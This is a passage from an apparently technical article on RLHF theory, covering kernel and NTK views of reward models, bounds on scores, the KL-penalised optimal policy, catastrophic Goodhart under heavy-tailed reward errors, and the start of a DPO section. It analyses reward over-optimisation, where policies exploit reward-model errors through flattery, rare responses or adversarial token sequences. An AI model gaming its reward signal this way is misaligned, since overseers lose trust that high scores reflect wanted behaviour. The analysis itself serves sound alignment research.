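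They trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings, to rule out differences in the preference data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap. A reward model based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from another team, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserves the language model's ability to generate text.

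Under the NTK formula, the base models could differ in their initial scores $f_0$ or in their kernel $\Theta$, and either could explain the result. A standard reward model replaces the language model's output layer with a new head, so there is no particular reason for its initial scores to favour "love". Its features, and therefore its kernel, do come from pretraining, so the kernel is the likelier explanation, although the experiment does not separate the two. If the kernel is responsible, choosing a base model partly means choosing a kernel, and the preference data override that choice only gradually.

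### Layer normalisation and bounded scores

Ziomek and colleagues use the NTK to ask whether a network's output can grow without limit away from its data. Their answer depends on layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so that the overall size of the activations no longer matters.

For infinitely wide, fully connected networks with ReLU or similar units and no layer normalisation, there is provably a finite training dataset that makes the expected output unbounded. Taking the expectation over random initialisations removes $f_0$ and leaves a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs. Without normalisation, the kernel grows with the size of the new input, and the proof constructs a dataset for which the growing terms do not cancel.

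One layer normalisation anywhere in the network changes this. The kernel then satisfies $\Theta(x,x)\le C$ at every input, and the expected output is bounded for every dataset, provided that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of $\Theta(X,X)$ is positive. We can derive the bound from the RKHS norm. The expected output $\bar f$ is the function of smallest norm that fits the labels, so

$$\lVert\bar f\rVert_\Theta^2 = Y^\top\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y \le \frac{\lVert Y\rVert^2}{\lambda_{\min}} \le \frac{n\max_i y_i^2}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

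Combining this with $|\bar f(x)|\le\lVert\bar f\rVert_\Theta\sqrt{\Theta(x,x)}$ gives

$$|\bar f(x)| \le \max_i|y_i|\,\sqrt{\frac{Cn}{\lambda_{\min}}}.$$

The bound published by Ziomek and colleagues instead puts $\max_i|y_i|$ inside the square root, which cannot be right in general. Multiplying every label by 100 multiplies the fitted function by 100 but their bound by only 10. With one training input labelled 100 and a kernel with $\Theta(x,x)=C$ everywhere, their bound is 10, but the network outputs 100 at the training input. Correcting the bound does not change their qualitative conclusion.

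The corrected bound can be very loose. With 1,000 labels between −5 and 5, $C=1$ and $\lambda_{\min}=0.01$, it allows outputs as large as 1,581. For comparisons with the penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert r\rVert^2$, another bound does not involve $\lambda_{\min}$. The fitted reward's objective value is at most $n\log2$, the value for the zero function, so its norm is at most $\sqrt{2n\log2/\lambda}$ and its scores are at most $\sqrt C$ times that bound.

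Ziomek and colleagues found the predicted difference in experiments with small networks. They fitted networks to points from a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the data, the networks without layer normalisation continued in a straight line, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off. They also trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a small surface area, then tested them on larger proteins. On these, the networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance and those without it 31%, although the two kinds did about equally well on small proteins.

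Ziomek and colleagues prove that a network with layer normalisation can minimise the training loss and still have arbitrarily large outputs away from the training data. For example, suppose a feature entering the last layer is zero in all the training data. The weight on that feature doesn't affect the loss, so it can be as large as we like, and so can the output on inputs where the feature is not zero. The guarantee of bounded outputs therefore depends on how gradient descent selects a minimiser, just as the representer theorem depends on the penalty.

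Bounded scores can also be wrong. If layer normalisation follows the first linear layer, the NTK depends on two inputs only through what Ziomek and colleagues call their soft-cosine similarity. For inputs that are single numbers, it is

$$S(x,x') = \frac{xx'+s^2}{\sqrt{(x^2+s^2)(x'^2+s^2)}},$$

where $s$ sets the scale of the bias terms. Take $S$ itself as the kernel, with $s=1$, and refit the warmth example, in which a labeller preferred a slightly warm response ($x=1$) to a neutral one ($x=0$). With $\lambda=0.1$ as before, the neutral response scores −0.64, the slightly warm one 0.64 and gushing flattery ($x=10$) 1.47. No response can score above 1.54, but among warm responses the score keeps rising with warmth, so a policy would still choose the most flattering response it could produce. The bound limits how much higher flattery scores without changing the order.

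Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that stable extrapolation may be incorrect, since a linear trend does continue in some datasets. The guarantee matters even less for reward models. Modern language models already normalise their activations, usually including those that feed the last layer, so a reward head with finite weights can only give bounded scores. Every token also has a fixed vector, so a response cannot go to infinity as a number can. Over-optimisation is still possible, because it can happen whenever a bad response scores higher than a good one.

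### When the features change

In a network of ordinary width, the NTK changes as the network learns. A small example shows how much. Take the reward $r(x)=a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2$, a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Its NTK is

$$\Theta(x,x') = (a_1^2+b_1^2)\,x_1x'_1 + (a_2^2+b_2^2)\,x_2x'_2.$$

If all four weights start at 0.1, both features have a kernel coefficient of 0.02. Suppose the comparisons vary only the first feature and training raises its weight $a_1b_1$ to 1.63, the slope in the linear version of the warmth example. The first coefficient is then 3.26, 163 times its starting value, while the second is still 0.02. If two responses differ equally in both features, the features contribute equally to the distance between them before training, but the first contributes nearly all of it afterwards.

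An exact formula still exists if the learning rate is infinitesimal. Write $\Theta_t$ for the kernel at time $t$ and $m_i(t)$ for the score gap in comparison $i$. After training for time $T$,

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^T \sigma(-m_i(t))\,\big[\Theta_t(x,w_i)-\Theta_t(x,l_i)\big]\,dt.$$

This resembles the earlier sum, but the labels now influence the kernel as well as the coefficients. The span of the data and the unseen component are therefore not fixed. The error bounds from the previous section do not carry over, because they require a kernel chosen without using the labels. One could compute a power function with the kernel from before or after training, but neither would provide a guarantee.

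### A representer theorem for ReLU networks

Another approach is to drop kernels and prove a representer theorem for networks directly. *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (2020) does this for networks with a single hidden layer. It considers fitting functions under a penalty resembling total variation, and shows that the solutions include networks with finitely many units. The functions form a Banach space whose norm does not come from an inner product.

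The penalty is closely related to weight decay, the usual name for penalising the squared weights of a network. A single ReLU unit, $v\max(0,\,u^\top x-b)$, computes the same function if $u$ and $b$ are multiplied by a positive constant and $v$ is divided by it. Among all such rescalings, the smallest value of $\frac12(v^2+\lVert u\rVert^2)$ is $|v|\,\lVert u\rVert$. Weight decay on a network of these units therefore amounts to penalising the sum of $|v|\,\lVert u\rVert$ over the units. Like the sum of absolute weights in the earlier example with two features, this penalty favours solutions with few active units. *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes the corresponding norm as "sparsity-promoting".

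The theorem says much less about unlabelled inputs than the kernel version does. Suppose responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words have scores of 0, 0, 1 and 3, and write $x$ for length in hundreds of words. Two networks fit these scores exactly:

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\,x-2.5), \qquad h(x) = \max(0,\,x-2)+\max(0,\,x-3).$$

Both networks have a penalty of 2, the smallest possible, because the slope has to rise from 0 to 2 between the first two responses and the last two. But at 250 words, $f$ gives 0 and $h$ gives 0.5. The bend in $f$ is at 250 words, where there is no training input, whereas the kernel theorem would centre every term on a training input. Both networks give a 2,000-word response a score of 35, because extending a straight line doesn't increase the penalty.

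The kernel theorem gave a unique answer once we had chosen the kernel. In a neural reward model, the features depend partly on the training data, and even minimising the penalised objective exactly does not always determine the score of a new response.

### Do networks fall back to a constant?

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that deep networks' predictions often move towards a constant, rather than following a straight line, as inputs become less like the training data. The constant was usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, such as the average label under squared error. They found this on eight datasets, mostly of images but including Amazon reviews, with three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers.

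They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing hidden vectors that align poorly with the weights of later layers. The signal shrinks from layer to layer until the bias terms, which do not depend on the input, dominate the output. The pattern had exceptions, notably adversarial inputs, which are constructed to fool the network. That exception matters for reward models because training a policy to raise the score is also a search for inputs that the reward model scores incorrectly.

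Ziomek and colleagues suggest how to reconcile this finding with their theorem about unbounded outputs. In very high dimensions, most pairs of inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the kind of dataset that makes an output explode is unlikely to arise. The NTK of a ReLU network is also approximately constant in such dimensions for inputs of moderate size.

A later experiment on pretrained language models, including reward models, found that the fallback value depends on particular training examples. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to predict whether an answer to a factual question was correct, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model lacked the knowledge to answer it. One training set had only correct answers to unfamiliar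 questions, and the other had only incorrect ones. On new unfamiliar questions, the predictions of the reward model trained on the first set moved towards 1, and those of the other moved towards 0, whether or not the answers were correct. In both sets, half the answers to familiar questions were correct, so an average over all the training labels would not explain the result.

The same study found that this can lead to overestimated rewards in a more realistic task. One reward model was trained on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, which often contained correct facts that Llama 2 did not know. It greatly overestimated the rewards of responses on unfamiliar subjects. Another was trained on Llama 2's own writing, which tended to be wrong on those subjects, and did not overestimate the rewards. After reinforcement learning against the first model, 53% of the facts in the generated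 biographies were true, compared with 64% for the second. Reversion to a fallback value therefore makes a reward model cautious only if its unfamiliar training examples have low rewards.

These reward models learned from absolute labels. When a reward model learns from comparisons instead, no constant is better than any other, because a constant cancels from every comparison. The loss therefore doesn't push the fallback value below the scores of familiar responses, so a policy may be able to raise its reward just by producing unfamiliar responses, as with a local kernel.

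## What does the KL penalty constrain?

The fitted reward stays fixed while developers optimise the policy, so the KL-penalised problem has an exact solution. This solution shows how the reward model's predictions away from its training data affect the policy.

### The optimal policy

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Define a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its score:

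$$\hat\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\hat r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, we get, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

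Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\hat\pi$ is the unique optimum. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves this identity for bounded rewards. The argument also holds for unbounded rewards if $Z$ is finite.

In the earlier example with two responses, the reference policy apologises 10% of the time and the reward model mistakenly scores the apology one point higher than the other response. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy apologises 23% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of an apology are $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times those under the reference policy, so the optimal policy apologises 99.96% of the time.

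Now put the fitted reward's kernel expansion into the formula. For a norm-penalised reward model trained on comparisons,

$$\log\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac1\beta\sum_{i=1}^n \theta_i\,\big[k(y,w_i)-k(y,l_i)\big] - \log Z,$$

where $y$ inside the kernel stands for the prompt and response together. The policy's log-ratio is the reward's expansion divided by $\beta$, less a constant for each prompt. So the representer theorem does describe the optimal policy, but only because the policy inherits the reward's form.

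Changing $\beta$ rescales every coefficient by the same factor, so it cannot change the relative weights of the comparisons, as changing $\lambda$ sometimes can, or which of two responses gains more probability relative to the reference policy. With a single comparison, $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are interchangeable, because the policy depends only on $\theta/\beta$. In the warmth example, fitting the linear model with $\lambda=1$ and optimising with $\beta \approx 0.12$ gives the same policy as fitting it with $\lambda=0.1$ and optimising with $\beta=0.5$.

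The reward model's errors carry over in the same way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as a weighted average of a true part and a spurious part, and both appear in the exponent of the optimal policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that would be optimal for the true reward $r^*$. Then

$$\hat\pi(y) \propto \pi^*(y)\, e^{(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))/\beta}.$$

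*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this factor to explain why errors in the reward are much more harmful when optimising with a smaller penalty. The error is divided by $\beta$ and then exponentiated.

In the earlier table, the norm-penalised model scores the dangerous response at 3 and the safe response at 2. Suppose the reference policy produces the dangerous response once for every 10,000 safe ones. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy produces it once for every 1,350 safe ones. With $\beta=0.1$, it produces the dangerous response more than twice as often as the safe one. The model with a stray weight on danger scores the dangerous response 3 points higher than the safe one, instead of 1, so even with $\beta=0.5$ the ratio is about 1 to 25. A large $\beta$ helps here only because the reference policy rarely produces the dangerous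 response.

### One comparison, continued

Suppose the warmth $x$ of a policy's response follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The linear reward model fitted to one comparison was $\hat r(x) = 1.63x$. Multiplying the normal density by $e^{1.63x/\beta}$ shifts its mean to $1.63/\beta$ and leaves its variance unchanged.

Suppose the true reward is $x - x^2/6$, which rises until $x=3$ and then falls. It is higher for slight warmth than for neutrality, which matches the labeller's preference. At policy mean $m$, the expected true reward is $m-(m^2+1)/6$ and the divergence from the reference policy is $m^2/2$.

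| $\beta$ | Mean warmth | KL divergence | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 8.2 | 33 | 13 | −3.1 |
| 0.1 | 16.3 | 133 | 27 | −28 |

This is over-optimisation, because the proxy reward keeps rising down the table while the true reward rises and then collapses. The best value of $\beta$ is about 0.54, which puts the mean at 3. Below about 0.27, the policy does worse than the reference.

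The comparison doesn't determine the value 0.54, because that value depends on how quickly people tire of warmth. If the true reward were $x-x^2/3$, the labeller would still prefer the response at 1 to the one at 0, and the fitted reward would be the same. But $\beta=0.5$ would give an expected true reward of −0.62, lower than the reference policy's −0.33.

Replacing the linear kernel makes more difference than adjusting the penalty. The squared-exponential model's reward peaks at $x=1.54$. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that was disastrous for the linear model, its optimal policy stays close to $x=1.5$ and has an expected true reward of about 1.1. The squared-exponential kernel would do badly, though, if people really wanted responses with a warmth of 10. With either kernel, the KL penalty determines how far the policy moves towards responses the reward model scores highly, and the kernel and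 the comparisons determine which responses those are.

### Why the KL penalty has no representer theorem of its own

Could the KL penalty constrain the policy in the way the norm penalty constrains the reward? We can write a policy as $\pi_g(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{g(y)}$, where $g$ is its log-ratio to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, up to a constant. The proof of the representer theorem removes the part of a function that is zero at every training input, which leaves the loss unchanged and reduces the penalty.

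Neither step works for $g$. The policy's objective includes an average of the reward over every response the policy can produce, so the values of $g$ at a short list of inputs don't determine the objective. Removing part of $g$ at responses no labeller has seen changes the expected reward and may also increase the KL penalty.

Argyriou and colleagues showed that a representer theorem holds for a differentiable penalty only if the penalty is a function of an RKHS norm. The KL penalty is not such a function. For example, if the space contains constant functions, adding a constant to $g$ changes its norm but not the policy or its KL divergence.

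Unlike a kernel, the KL penalty does not depend on how similar responses are. Suppose the reference policy gives 100-word, 200-word and 400-word responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If we require the probability of a 100-word response to be 0.6 and otherwise minimise the KL divergence, the other two probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, giving 0.24 and 0.16. Under the squared-exponential kernel, 200 words is much more similar to 100 than 400 is, so a policy whose log-ratio followed that kernel would multiply the probability of a 200-word response by a larger factor than that of a 400-word response. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) describes the same property in generative models of the kind used for images, where a KL penalty leads to reweighting the reference distribution, whereas a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance, which increases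 with how far probability moves, leads to transporting it.

There is a theorem for KL divergence that resembles the representer theorem, but it starts from different constraints. Suppose we want the distribution $p$ closest to $p_0$ in KL divergence for which certain functions $h_1,\dots,h_J$ have specified averages. If a distribution of the form

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^J \alpha_j h_j(y)\Big)$$

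has the required averages, it is the solution. For any other distribution $q$ with those averages, the average of $\log(p^*/p_0)$ is the same under $q$ as under $p^*$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_0).$$

This equation serves the same purpose as Pythagoras' theorem in the kernel proof. It shows that any departure from $p^*$ adds to the divergence without helping to meet the constraints. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) applies the result to generative models whose outputs should have particular average properties.

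Altun and Smola (2006), in *Unifying Divergence Minimization and Statistical Inference via Convex Duality*, connect this problem with penalised fitting. If the averages need only be approximately right, the equivalent problem for the coefficients $\alpha_j$ is maximum a posteriori estimation, which fits by likelihood with a penalty from a prior. The tolerance in the constraints becomes a penalty on the size of the exponent. So minimising a KL divergence can be equivalent to fitting with a norm penalty, but the two penalties in RLHF are not related in this way.

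In RLHF, the policy step uses only the fitted reward $\hat r$, with coefficient $1/\beta$. By the theorem, the log-ratio is therefore $\hat r/\beta$ plus a constant, but the theorem does not determine the form of $\hat r$ itself. If developers fit $\hat r$ without a norm penalty and it has an unseen component, the log-ratio contains that component divided by $\beta$.

Estimating a KL divergence from samples can also produce a finite expansion in kernel functions. *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (2008) represents the ratio of two densities as a function in an RKHS and fits it to samples from both. The fitted ratio is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the samples. The solution stays in the span of these functions because the objective includes a separate penalty on the squared RKHS norm.

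### How little a rare response costs

For small changes to the policy, the KL penalty does behave like a squared norm. Let $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}e^{\varepsilon g}$ with $\varepsilon$ small. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \varepsilon\,\mathbb E_\pi[g] - \log \mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\varepsilon g}\big].$$

To second order in $\varepsilon$, the first term is $\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[g] + \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(g)$ and the second subtracts $\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[g] + \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(g)$. The divergence is therefore about half the variance of the log-ratio under the reference policy. (In the warmth example this holds exactly, even for large changes.)

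On a finite set of responses, this variance is a squared norm on functions whose average under the reference policy is zero. Its kernel is

$$k(y,y') = \frac{\mathbf 1\{y=y'\}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1.$$

Every pair of different responses has the same similarity, −1, whatever the responses contain. The bound that this kernel gives is

$$|g(y)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(g)}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1}.$$

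For rare responses, the second factor is close to $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. It is about 10 for a response with a reference probability of 1%, and 1,000 for one with a probability of one in a million. Suppose the divergence is 0.02, so the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.2. The upper bound on the log-ratio is then about 2 for the first response and about 200 for the second. The second bound has no effect, because a log-ratio of 13.8 would already raise that response's probability to 1.

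The variance formula assumes that the log-ratio is small at every response. When a policy makes a very rare response common, we need the exact divergence. Moving a probability of $\alpha$ to a response with reference probability $q$, and shrinking everything else in proportion, costs

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}.$$

With $q = e^{-20}$, about one in 485 million, and $\alpha = 0.01$, the KL divergence is 0.144 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The variance formula gives less than a millionth of a nat. The exact value is still small compared with the 0.51 nats for a policy that splits evenly between the plain answer and the apology in the earlier example. The divergence also grows slowly as the response becomes rarer under the reference. Giving a 1% chance to a response with a reference probability of $e^{-100}$ produces a divergence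 of 0.94 nats.

If a response with reference probability $e^{-s}$ scores $\Delta$ points of reward above the other responses, and those all have equal scores, the optimal policy multiplies its odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The response therefore becomes the policy's most common choice once $\Delta$ exceeds about $\beta s$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 20$, a mistaken lead of 1.54 points gives the response a 1% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives it a 50% chance. The same formula applies to a class of similar responses with the same score, where $e^{-s}$ is the reference probability of the class.

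This threshold is lowest, relative to the possible error, for responses far from the training data. Labellers are unlikely ever to see a response with a probability of $e^{-20}$, so the power function there could be large, but an overestimate of more than 2 points is enough to overcome the KL penalty.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Whether a policy can exploit such responses with almost no KL penalty depends on the proxy reward's distribution under the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$, and light-tailed otherwise.

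They prove that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean, and any $M$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, there is another distribution with a mean above $M$ and a KL divergence from the first below $\varepsilon$. The construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, keeping the proportions on each side of the threshold as they were. Since the raised part lies above $t$, it adds at least about $c$ to the mean. The divergence is at most about

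$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)},$$

which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because with a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

With $c=10$, the construction raises the mean by about 15 for a heavy tail, $P(X>t)=t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$, and by about 10 for a light one, $P(X>t)=e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
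|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets the same improvement with less and less divergence by producing a more extreme response less often. If $c$ also grows slowly, the mean goes to infinity while the divergence goes to zero.

With a light tail this is impossible. For any $s>0$ at which the average of $e^{sX}$ is finite under the reference distribution $Q$, the identity at the start of this section gives

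$$\mathbb E_P[X] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log\mathbb E_Q[e^{sX}]}{s}.$$

A finite divergence therefore allows only a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the improvement in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does.

The heavy-tail theorem also applies to language models. Because a score depends only on the finished text, we can choose a policy that reweights responses by their scores alone. Its KL divergence from the reference policy then equals the divergence between the two policies' score distributions. If the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The small divergence keeps their true reward close to that of the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when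 it becomes a target. Such a policy would also be hard to detect by sampling, because it behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time.

These results hold even if the error is not independent of the true reward, but they show only that such policies exist. With a heavy-tailed proxy, $Z$ is infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too.

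Their positive result concerns an error $X = \hat r - r^*$ and a true reward $V = r^*$ that are both light-tailed and independent of each other. If $V$ has no upper limit and the proxy's distribution is continuous, the optimal policy's expected true reward goes to infinity as $\beta$ goes to zero. The reason is that $e^{(X+V)/\beta}$ is a product of a factor for $X$ and a factor for $V$. With independence, the policy shifts the distribution of $V$ exactly as if there were no error. (Exponential tails count as light in their definition, but make $Z$ infinite once $\beta$ is small enough, so the theorem needs tails somewhat lighter than that.)

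The result depends mostly on the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. In the warmth example, the proxy is normally distributed and the error is light-tailed, yet the true reward falls to −28. The error, $0.63x + x^2/6$, grows with warmth, while the true reward has an upper limit of 1.5 and eventually falls as warmth increases.

It is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If we keep only responses with very high proxy scores, nearly all of them have large errors, so their true reward stays between −1 and 1. (Their paper gives its limit as 0. It should be 1, since a true reward near 1 needs slightly less help from the error,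 but the true reward still stops growing.)

That example selects responses above a threshold instead of applying a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for this selection method when error and true reward are independent. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true reward back to its average before selection, so the weakness is not peculiar to KL divergence. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward goes to infinity as the threshold rises.

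A norm penalty with a bounded kernel rules out heavy-tailed scores, because it keeps the fitted scores bounded. With a linear kernel, the scores can have tails as heavy as those of the features. The two penalties partly complement each other, because a KL penalty limits the expected proxy reward only if the scores have light tails, which a norm penalty with a suitable kernel guarantees.

A language model with a limited response length can produce only finitely many responses, so their scores are bounded. Kwa and colleagues treat the scores as heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and follow a heavy-tailed distribution over that range. They looked for this in two open reward models. The first model's scores for random token sequences looked approximately normal. The second model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail, and its scores for 16,000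 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal.

Ordinary sampling provides little information about extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that the second model scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A better search might find a worse case, since there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But they found heavier tails when they trained a policy with a KL penalty to attack a reward model through unnatural token sequences.

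Light-tailed errors do not explain the over-optimisation seen in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the true reward, because people dislike the features that produce the highest scores. If so, the warmth example is closer to the usual failure than the heavy-tailed example is. Theoretical guarantees are also limited. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves bounds for rewards that the chosen class of functions cannot represent exactly, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed errors as an open problem.

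Penalising the probability ratio itself more strongly would discourage the policy from moving probability to responses that are rare under the reference policy. One such penalty is the Rényi divergence of order 2, $\log\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Moving 1% of the probability to a response with reference probability $e^{-20}$ gives a Rényi divergence of 10.8, compared with a KL divergence of 0.144. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. Such a limit does not change the reward model's errors.

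### What the penalty secures

A policy with a finite KL penalty never produces a response that the reference policy cannot, however highly the reward model scores it. This rarely excludes much, because language models seldom give a response zero probability. The policy can still make rare outputs common, and *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* found that reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty mostly did this to an image model.

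A very small divergence also directly limits how far the expected true reward can fall. If the true reward's highest and lowest values differ by $R$, Pinsker's inequality implies that the policy's expected true reward is at most $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ below the reference policy's. With $R=10$ and a divergence of 0.02, the loss is at most 1 point. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 10 points, which guarantees nothing because the loss can never exceed $R$.

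For the optimal policy we can also bound the ratio of probabilities. Because $Z$ is at least $e^{\bar r/\beta}$, where $\bar r$ is the average score under the reference policy,

$$\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le e^{(\hat r(y)-\bar r)/\beta}.$$

If no response scores more than 2 points above the average, the ratio is at most 7.4 with $\beta=1$ but may reach 485 million with $\beta=0.1$. The reward model's mean squared error under the optimal policy is at most its error under the reference policy multiplied by the same factor. When the labelled responses come from the reference policy, this ratio is also the quantity $B$ in Ma and colleagues' theorems about covariate shift, so those theorems give a useful guarantee with $\beta=1$ but may not with $\beta=0.1$.

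Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate exactly how much reward the optimal policy gains. Averaging the formula $\hat r = \beta\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$ under each policy and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[\hat r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big].$$

Earlier work found that the gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. This relationship is exact when the scores are normally distributed, as in the warmth example, and approximately right for small changes, but it does not hold in general.

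They also derive the change in the average of any other quantity. For the true reward it is

$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(r^*,\; \frac{e^{\hat r/\beta}}{Z}\right) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r^*,\hat r)}{\beta},$$

where the approximation holds for large $\beta$. With a strong enough penalty, optimisation therefore improves the true reward whenever it correlates positively with the proxy on the reference policy's own responses. Labellers could check this on ordinary samples, without any knowledge of rare responses. In the warmth example with $\beta=5$, the approximation predicts a gain of 0.33, and the actual gain is 0.31. With $\beta=0.1$ it predicts a gain of 16 when the true reward actually falls by 28.

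If the true and fitted rewards are negatively correlated, the penalty can only limit the loss of true reward. In the earlier example, where more helpful answers tended to contain more dangerous detail, the true reward $h-5g$ and the fitted reward $h$ had a covariance of −1.5. The optimal policy then loses $1.5/\beta$ points of true reward for every value of $\beta$, so the best choice is not to optimise at all.

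The covariance formula needs only samples from the reference policy, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues could estimate the largest possible gain in proxy reward for each KL divergence before training anything. They compared this limit with the gains from actual methods on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-N came close to the limit for $N$ from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, a related method that compares several responses to the same prompt, gained much less reward at every divergence tested. Policies trained with PPO or GRPO therefore differ from the optimal policy $\hat\pi$, so the formulas for $\hat\pi$, including the kernel expansion of its log-ratio, describe them only approximately.

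## What happens when the penalty is imposed only on the training data?

Inverting the formula for the optimal policy gives the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or sampling from the policy. The derivation includes the KL penalty, but DPO does not measure it on the policy's own responses. This leaves responses outside the data much less constrained than when developers first fit a reward model and then optimise against it.

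### From a reward to a log-ratio

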